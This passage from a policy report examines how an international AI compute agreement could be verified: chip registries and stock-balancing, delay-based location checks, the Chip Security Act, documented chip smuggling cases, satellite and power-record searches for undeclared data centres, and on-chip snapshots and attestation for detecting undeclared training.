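A chip registry would combine these records under each chip's serial number, along with its current owner and site. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations and six would track production, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how a registry would work under Plan A, a proposal for a deal between the US and China. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections,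 and owners would need government permission to resell chips. Without some rule like this on resale, a registry would gradually go out of date as chips changed hands.

### Balancing the books

Inspectors can check the registry with a sum that nuclear inspectors also use for uranium and plutonium:

opening stock + production + imports - exports - retirements - closing stock = chips unaccounted for

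A country that starts the year with 400,000 AI chips, makes 50,000, imports 300,000, exports 20,000 and retires 30,000 should have 700,000 at the end. If inspectors find 688,000, then 12,000 are unaccounted for. That many H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 24 days. A surplus would mean that chips had arrived without an import record.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, which inspectors have to weigh and sample as it moves through pipes and tanks. Each chip is a separate object with its own number, so in principle a registry can match the actual stock exactly, and inspectors can test it by checking a sample of chips. If 1% of the entries in a registry are false, a random sample of 299 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry (0.99^299 is about 0.05). This holds whether the registry lists 50,000 chips or 5 million. To find chips missing from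 the registry, inspectors would also have to pick chips from the racks and look up their numbers.

Neither balancing a country's chip accounts nor checking samples at its declared sites can reveal a chip that is missing from those accounts and held elsewhere. If a country leaves 20,000 smuggled chips out of both its imports and its closing stock, its accounts still balance. The gap appears only in the accounts of whoever made or exported the chips, so the count has to begin at the factory and cover every country.

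Nobody has used serial numbers to do this calculation for the whole world. The closest substitute comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes statistics on AI, and Koopmanschap and Barten use its figures.

| Owner | Chips |
|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million |
| Chinese owners, not broken down by company | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, a mix of smaller companies and unknowns | 3.36 million |
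| Total | 20.2 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the 4.5 million outside the first row is traceable, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The figures seem to describe the stock at about the end of 2025, and factories have added many more chips since. The figures may also measure computing power rather than the number of physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

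An error of 1% in a stock of that size is about 200,000 chips, enough for two clusters of 100,000, each of which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month if the chips were H100s. Larger errors are easy to make. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. This had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is as large as the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unexplained.

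Epoch AI has to infer most of its chip figures from company revenue and analysts' estimates. Its *Methodology* describes dividing Nvidia's revenue among chip models and rounding minor models down to zero. Epoch AI is least confident in its count of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to *AI Chip Sales*, and its totals leave out unsold inventory. An agreement that gave access to the factories' own records should allow much more accurate counts, although nobody will know how much more accurate until it is tried.

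Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only about 15% of them, or 3 million.

### Measuring distance by delay

An inspector who counts chips in a data centre learns where they were that day. Some people have proposed checking the chips' location between visits by measuring how long each chip takes to respond to a message.

The chip needs a private key, a secret number stored inside it. It uses the key to sign messages so that anybody can confirm which chip signed them, and nobody without the key can forge the signature. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Because the number is new each time, the chip can't prepare its answer in advance.

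Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the query was sent, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the sender. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 km.

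Whether this is precise enough depends on how far apart the permitted and restricted locations are. If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away. But response times to a server in Hong Kong can't show whether a chip is in Hong Kong or just across the boundary in Shenzhen, because 30 km adds only 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip. Using several servers in different directions can narrow the area, but the method will seldom identify a building.

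A quick answer proves only that the chip's key is nearby. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security issue, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before parties can rely on such checks. A correct location also doesn't show who is renting the chip or whether it is training a model, which on-chip records of use would have to establish. A chip may fail to answer because it was moved, it broke down or its owner switched it off, so an agreement would have to give owners a deadline for presenting an unresponsive chip to an inspector.

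### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks or something similar for advanced chips sent abroad. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, the last of the congressional leaders who had to consent agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

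The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House committee approved, which gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". This can be a location check by signal, or a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners will have time to prepare unless inspections are random or at very short notice. Nuclear inspectors have the same concern, and the objection seems right where the department chooses audits. The final text may differ, although Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal.

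The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing.

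On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for audits by the US government. The requirement does not cover neoclouds inside the US. The software and the bill also serve only the US government, whereas an international agreement would need location checks whose results China could trust as well.

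### How real diversions came to light

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling has tested how well ordinary business records reveal missing chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to an intermediary company, most of them for onward shipment to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number of chips at about 80,000. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth reached China. They also argue that the intermediary could not store or use so many servers, something a visitor could have noticed.

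Something close to the balance equation has been applied to Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, since most appear to be newer models. These chips could be in storage, in transit or at a site that nobody catalogued, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's range for the number diverted starts at zero. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks through public records, found that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure with possible Chinese ties.

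Epoch AI found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Some of the difference may be innocent, because countries don't always record goods in transit in the same way. Some of the chips may also be part of the Supermicro case. The US had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

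Searches for individual shipments found far less. C4ADS identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in about six months. These are useful leads, but the shipments are worth only about 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. A single inspection can also miss a diversion. Epoch AI lists an order of about 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions, even though its size had triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff.

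In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, found a chip made by TSMC inside. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, notes that TSMC is under investigation for possibly breaching US export controls. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC would have known how many chips it had made and for which customer, but the customer on paper wasn't the real one. Chips can therefore go to the wrong place even when the production count is exact, unless somebody also checks who the buyers are. The teardown examined the chip itself, so false paperwork couldn't affect the result, but it came after the chips had been delivered.

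Estimates of the total have to guess at what nobody found. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of all the figures into H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Smuggled H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

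CNAS (2025), an American think tank, put its central estimate at about 140,000 chips, many of them older and slower than an H100. Epoch AI calculated its total in two ways. The first starts with the alleged diversions, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for claims that may be false or overstated, and allows for cases that never surfaced. This gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each sells, which gives 700,000.

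That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The share of smuggling that is detected is a guess, with a central value of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI concedes that the evidence isn't good enough to tell a detection rate of 10% from one of 80% with confidence. The estimates in the table also aren't independent, since ChinaTalk's builds on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's grey-market calculation uses parts of the CNAS model.

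Smuggled chips would be a problem for an agreement from the first day. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. They are missing from legal export records, so other countries couldn't check whether China had included them in its opening declaration. The estimate's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is too imprecise to reveal a hidden cluster of 100,000.

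### Surveillance, back doors and chips already sold

Some critics of Plan A see a register of chips as the beginning of a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the US already regulates the makers and sellers of controlled medicines in much the same way, through registration, inspections and a database of sales, and has not become a dystopia. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules would apply to factories and data centres, not to phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and nobody could enlist that many in secret.

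The comparison with medicines is convincing as it applies to ordinary people. The exemption for consumer devices is less secure, because the estimate is for a frontier model. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a violator would need far fewer devices, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect consumer chips to become more useful as methods for training over slow connections improve. If the parties chose a very low limit, they might eventually have to extend the registry to powerful gaming chips.

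Location checks also raise fears of back doors, hidden ways for outsiders to get into a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the Chip Security Act would create new vulnerabilities in the systems the chips run, including those of American allies. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that signal-based location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. It adds that the US could approve more exports if it could see where the chips went.

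A location check that works by signing a random number reveals little apart from a chip's rough location, and both sides' engineers could examine a published design. But Plan A would eventually add software that lets either the US or China stop the chips from working. A buyer who distrusts the supplier has good reason to treat that differently from a location check, and may doubt that the supplier would stop at the simpler function. For countries that refuse any such function, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. This requires no change to the chips, but inspectors have to enter the building.

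Checks built into new chips don't cover the roughly 20 million already sold. The version of the bill that Rehman quotes applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it wouldn't cover a chip that stays where it is. Scher and Thiergart mention adding a second processor beside existing chips to confirm their location, but the owner first has to reveal that the chips exist. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find the existing stock by combining supply-chain records with other evidence, such as power use and whistleblower reports.

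The problem of undeclared older chips would ease only partly with time. Some fail each year, and the rest become a smaller share of the world's compute as factories produce new, registered chips. But 100,000 undeclared H100s that still work can do as large a training run as before, however many newer chips exist.

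## Finding data centres that were not declared

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s needs a building, about 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity (roughly what 80,000 American homes use) and a way to get rid of heat, because nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat. Other states can look for the building, the power supply and the heat even if they know nothing about how the chips got there.

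States would look for undeclared data centres partly with national technical means, the arms control term for a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which work without the other side's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates such methods from those that need the suspected country's approval and those that depend on special rules for hardware.

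Private researchers can search too. In the summer of 2021, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found more than 100 suspected nuclear missile silos under construction in western China by studying commercial satellite images (CNAS, 2021). Data centres are harder to find this way. Silos have a distinctive shape and require excavation, while a data centre is a large box-shaped building, and a small one can fit inside an existing building.

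### What a large site looks like from above

From orbit, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, with a long, flat and often pale roof. Epoch AI, which keeps a public catalogue of AI data centres, tells the two apart by the equipment outside. Cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, mostly diesel, form a row along the side. A nearby substation brings in power from the grid, although in China a plain building often covers it. A building with only lorries and loading areas visible around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

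Analysts can recognise these features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, but they need 30 centimetres or better to make out the small fans on some cooling units. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, photographing a country the size of China once would cost more than $140 million. Epoch AI therefore uses free, coarser images to spot cleared land and new roofs, and buys detailed images of places that look promising.

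Building a data centre takes months or years, and each new satellite image is another chance to notice the construction. Satellite companies also keep their old images, so analysts who suspect a building can check when it went up and when its cooling units arrived. These old images would be useful under an agreement, because a hidden site that runs on chips already sold might have been finished before the agreement began.

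The cooling equipment also indicates roughly how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, measures their size, and estimates cooling capacity in megawatts with a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW.

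Epoch AI believes that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but an estimate can be far off if its analysts misidentify the type of equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips get hotter, but the design shows that even a large site whose owner isn't hiding anything can lack visible fans, the most useful sign.

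Some satellites can measure the heat directly. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu claims that its thermal images, with pixels 3.5 metres wide, show when a data centre starts running, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu sells these images, so the claim needs independent testing. If it is right, analysts could tell a working site from an empty building. They still couldn't tell what was producing the heat, and DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu wants to use the same method to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns. Clouds also block thermal infrared, although SatVu advertises monitoring in any weather.

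Researchers disagree about how much satellite images reveal. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the images provide little information about the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that satellites can't see chips indoors, but defends using images to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. It studied two sites, Khazna's Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found that company announcements didn't always match the images. The Federation's case is stronger for the purposes of an international agreement, because misjudging a site's size by a factor of 1.4 matters far less than not knowing that it exists. But its researchers started with the names of both sites, so their study provides little evidence about whether images can be used to find an unknown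 one.

### Aircraft, electricity records, purchases and signals

Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side. However, they need access to the airspace, and a government with a large hidden site has strong reason to refuse it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even these better images show only the outside of a building.

Electricity records can give some indication of what a building is used for. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre draws a high and fairly constant amount around the clock. A steady 10 MW is 88 million kilowatt-hours a year, which an electricity company would notice. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity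 of more than 10,000 MW. Inspectors could use the records to list large, steady customers, but they would still have to work out which ones were training AI.

They would also need permission to see the electricity company's records, because the company is in the host country and may belong to its government. A site with its own power plant might not appear in those records at all. Other countries can use satellite images of the substation and power lines to estimate how much electricity a site could take, but not how much it uses.

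Purchases of foreign equipment leave records outside the host country. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes monitoring the procurement of equipment for building and running data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and confidential documents, since data centres need many specialised components besides chips. For example, if manufacturers have shipped a country enough large chillers for 500 MW of computing and its known data centres account for 400 MW, the remaining chillers may be in undeclared data centres, although hospitals and airports buy chillers too. Foreign suppliers will have no records of chillers that the country makes itself.

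Permit applications are most useful for finding data centres built by companies that follow the law, since a government building a secret site would presumably not publish its application. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and capacity, the address and the owner. Rules on publishing these documents vary even between American local governments.

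Signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, looks less promising. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building, while traffic to the outside world is modest and irregular. Other sensors can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, even underground, or the noise and electromagnetic emissions of the equipment. But these sensors have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten did not analyse either method in detail, and intelligence agencies don't publish what they can do.

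### Half the world's AI compute, found in the open

Epoch AI's catalogue gives some idea of how much a search can find using public sources. Epoch AI announced it in November 2025 in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, with 13 large sites, all in the United States. The 15% coverage that Koopmanschap and Barten cite dates from that month, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

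The 15% figure is now out of date. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44%, across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Coverage rose as Epoch AI extended its search, so the original 15% probably reflected how much searching had been done more than what satellites can find.

A data centre missing from Epoch AI's *Data centers* isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to big ones. The dataset has 99 sites totalling 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 206 MW each. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centres under 100 MW are missing and could add up to a significant amount of compute.

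The search also depends on people disclosing information, because Epoch AI usually starts from company announcements, news, social media and other databases. For example, its analysts learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched images of the county until they recognised Amazon's style of building. They have also found some sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centres they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park. Finding sites this way is closer to what an inspector would have to do, but it is easier in a business park full of data centres.

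Distance alone is not a great obstacle. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computing equipment. But the estimate draws partly on Huawei's own disclosures, and Huawei wasn't hiding the site. The catalogue can't show what share of concealed sites a search like this would find, because there is no list of concealed sites to compare it with.

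### Why detection gets harder below 10 MW

In 2025, the AI researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier that distinguishes data centres from other buildings in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

The paper doesn't report how many large sites the sample contained. If the classifier found ten out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% (at the 95% confidence level). If it found 30 out of 30, the rate could be as low as 90%. The paper also doesn't give the classifier's false-alarm rate. And because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the test can't show where in that range detection starts to fail.

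Their better argument for putting the limit near 10 MW is about cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Known data centres at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

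The counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim and are probably too low, since they miss many Chinese sites. Koopmanschap and Barten inferred the middle row from the other two.

Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers looks odd next to such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

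At 1 MW, a data centre's cooling equipment no longer stands out, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use air-cooled chillers. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container with a type of air conditioning found in 43% of American commercial buildings. That share might be quite different in China or the Gulf states, where analysts would need to know what ordinary buildings look like before they could identify unusual ones.

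On this basis, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that unconcealed sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though they warn that the figure depends on a single open analysis. Clymer's result shows that detection is possible at that size, but it doesn't establish how small a site a better-funded search could find, and intelligence agencies may already be able to find smaller ones.

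The limit is also better expressed in megawatts than in chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume, so a 10 MW site with the same hardware would hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents. If a future chip did twice as much work per watt as an H100, 10 MW could power 20,000 H100-equivalents. A violator with more efficient chips could therefore hide more compute at the same risk of discovery.

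All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if a state is, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. They describe this range as highly uncertain. The available evidence can't narrow it much, because Clymer could test his classifier only on sites that had already been identified, and Epoch AI's catalogue is also limited to such sites.

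Clusters in that range can complete runs of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in a month, so remote observation can't guarantee compliance with a limit at either level. It would be more useful for verifying a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a run of that size would take even 100,000 H100s most of a year.

The Plan A team, which proposes a deal between the United States and China, also estimated how much compute a secret project could have. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain. A reader's comment under the post quotes their estimate that a Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, that would be 20,000 to 280,000. The estimate assumes that both governments execute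 their plans competently and doesn't account for the chance of finding the project later.

### A hundred false alarms for five hidden sites

Suppose that inspectors run a classifier on images of 100,000 buildings, five of which are hidden data centres. Assume, for the sake of the example, that it wrongly flags 0.1% of the other buildings:

99,995 x 0.001 = about 100 false alarms

Even if the classifier finds all five hidden sites, it flags 105 buildings, so fewer than one in 20 of those flagged is a hidden data centre. The classifier is right about 99.9% of all the buildings, but ordinary buildings outnumber hidden data centres by 20,000 to one, so even this small error rate produces more false alarms than there are sites to find.

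*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that satellite images will be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. If an agreement allowed 20 such inspections a year, inspectors would need more than five years to visit all 105 buildings. If they chose the first year's 20 at random, they would have about a two-in-three chance of visiting at least one of the hidden sites. The other visits would take them to factories, hospitals and perhaps a few military buildings that have nothing to do with AI, and after many such visits a government might resist further inspections.

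Electricity records could shorten the list. Koopmanschap and Barten treat power use and appearance as independent signs, so a data centre that looks ordinary may still stand out by its power consumption. Assuming independence is reasonable for missed data centres but less so for false alarms, because a building with large cooling towers is likely to use a lot of electricity whatever goes on inside. Both tests would therefore flag many of the same innocent buildings.

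The number of false alarms grows quickly as the sites get smaller. If a hidden data centre could fit into any of a million buildings, the same error rate would produce 1,000 false alarms. The error rate would probably rise as well, because the classifier would have less information about each site.

### One training run in many buildings

If a violator divided 100,000 H100s among ten buildings, each building would draw 10 MW, close to the lower limit of what Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable. With 100 buildings, each would draw 1 MW and might have the same cooling equipment as a hospital.

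Splitting a training run between sites is impractical with ordinary methods, because the chips have to combine their adjustments to the model's parameters after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters of two bytes each, that means sending 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If a step takes ten seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting. Developers have therefore worked on methods that let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the chips wait only about 3% of the time, although the model may be somewhat worse for the same amount of compute.

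Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that verification may require monitoring even relatively small data centres. Without restrictions, they expect large training runs to take place in a few large data centres, where training is cheapest. But a state that wanted to evade a ban might spread the work over sites with, say, 5,000 chips each.

This was an argument about where the technology was heading, and the evidence since then is still indirect. Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate how fast training over slow connections was advancing. Epoch AI describes Meta's Prometheus as having more than one site, so developers already plan some data centres across several locations, but this is weak evidence that 100 sites of 1 MW could together train a frontier model over ordinary connections.

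Splitting a run also gives searchers more chances to find part of it. Suppose they have a 1% chance of finding any given 1 MW site. If there are 100 sites and the chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one is 63% (1 - 0.99^100). But the site they find holds only 1% of the chips. On its own, it would need eight years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, and it might look like an ordinary company or university cluster. The searchers would still have to show that it was part of a larger run, for instance from its contracts or its connections to other sites.

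Splitting a training run among many buildings does not reduce the number of chips it needs. If the split wasted 30% of the computation, the violator would need about 143,000 H100s instead of 100,000 to finish in the same month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore expects tracking chips from the factory onwards and whistleblower programmes to remain useful even if the work is split among relatively small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the search for hidden chips only has to succeed once, at the start of the agreement. That search would be for chips that had already been bought, about a million of which are unaccounted for in the public figures.

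## Checking declared data centres for undeclared training

Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the chips, but they can't see what the chips are doing. A company that declares 20,000 H100s for serving customers could use 5,000 of them to train a model. Those 5,000 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in two months, and the chip registry and satellite images would look the same.

Inspectors therefore need a specific claim that evidence could contradict. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds test equipment for AI verification, gives three examples. An operator might claim that certain chips do only inference, that the model running on them has passed agreed tests, or that a training run uses agreed code and data.

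The claim that a data centre runs only inference is the simplest, because any work that changes a model's parameters contradicts it. But chips running only inference could still produce the attempts that reinforcement learning trains on, so an agreement would also have to cover where the outputs go.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a model's total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, reveals too little about whether a rival is keeping to the rules. It calls for evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. Such evidence would help check compliance with almost any rule, including rules on what people may use a model for. Coarser evidence is easier to collect and may be enough to find a large undeclared training run.

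The proposals generally assume that an operator will cheat only if it can keep looking compliant. Inspectors therefore don't have to make every violation impossible, because failing a single check would expose the operator.

### Saved model states

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early scheme that much of the later work builds on. The scheme relies on the fact that a chip used in a training run holds some of the model's parameters in memory.

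Firmware (software built into the chip) occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters held on the chip to the chip's log. The company separately keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs. For every snapshot they find, the company has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. If it can't, the chip has done something the company did not declare.

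To keep the model secret, the company can hand over hashes instead of the parameters. A hash is a short string of characters computed from data, and in practice nobody can work backwards from it to the data. Changing the data changes the hash, so once a company has handed over the hash of a transcript, it can't secretly rewrite the transcript.

A company could still invent a transcript, so the two sides repeat parts of the training. They start from one intermediate copy of the model, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether they arrive at the next copy. Suppose a run of 10^25 FLOP is divided into 1,000 segments, each running from one copy to the next, and 100 of them are false. If inspectors repeat 29 segments chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. This takes about 3% of the original compute, or a little over eight days on 1,000 H100s.

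Snapshots can also test a claim that a chip does only inference, because training changes a model's parameters between snapshots, while answering questions does not.

The inspectors have to trust that the firmware records the memory's actual contents and that nobody has replaced the firmware. They also need a complete chip registry. Shavit presents the scheme as a set of open problems, and says that it will have to guarantee less if some of these can't be solved. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. These chips and ordinary consumer chips set a minimum size below which the scheme can't reliably detect a run.

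### How many chips to inspect

Random inspection works because a large training run leaves traces on many chips. If a site has N chips, k of them hold traces of a forbidden run, and inspectors examine s chips at random, then

probability of finding at least one = 1 - (1 - k/N)^s

If 1% of the chips hold traces, inspecting 300 at random gives a chance of 1 - 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one that does. As with samples from a chip registry, this chance depends heavily on the share of chips with traces and hardly at all on the total number of chips.

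| Share of chips with traces | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A violator can't easily avoid detection by training faster, because a faster run leaves traces on more chips. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP could occupy 1,000 chips for 290 days, leaving traces on 1% of the site's chips. Finishing in 29 days would take 10,000 chips, or 10% of the site, and inspecting 29 chips would then be enough to detect the run.

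The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise traces when they examine a chip that has them. If they recognise them only half the time, the chance of detection with 300 inspections is 78% instead of 95%. The formula also assumes that the logs go back far enough. Logs that cover only the past three months would not show a run that ended four months ago.

### Attestation by the chip

Shavit's scheme needs a chip whose records outsiders can trust. The usual method is attestation. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it is loading and signs the hash with a private key installed at the factory. An inspector compares this hash with the hash of the agreed software. If they match and the key is still secret, the chip loaded only the agreed software.

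Attestation exposes very little, because the inspector sees only a hash and a signature. It also needs no extra equipment on chips that already have the feature. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says some AI chips now offer attestation as part of "confidential computing", which also encrypts data while the chip is working on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says built-in features could eventually have smaller margins of error than any external device.

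Between rival states, however, the evidence comes from a chip that one of them made and the other holds. China would have to trust an American designer and whoever manages its keys. The United States would have to trust that nobody in the Chinese data centre had opened the chip and extracted its key. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, confidential computing typically gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It is also not yet practical for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose parameters take up several terabytes of memory.

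A chip can start with the right software and still not keep a trustworthy record of what it does afterwards. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. Anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's activity counters. The H100, which data centres use in huge numbers, therefore still lacks the logging that Shavit proposed in 2023.

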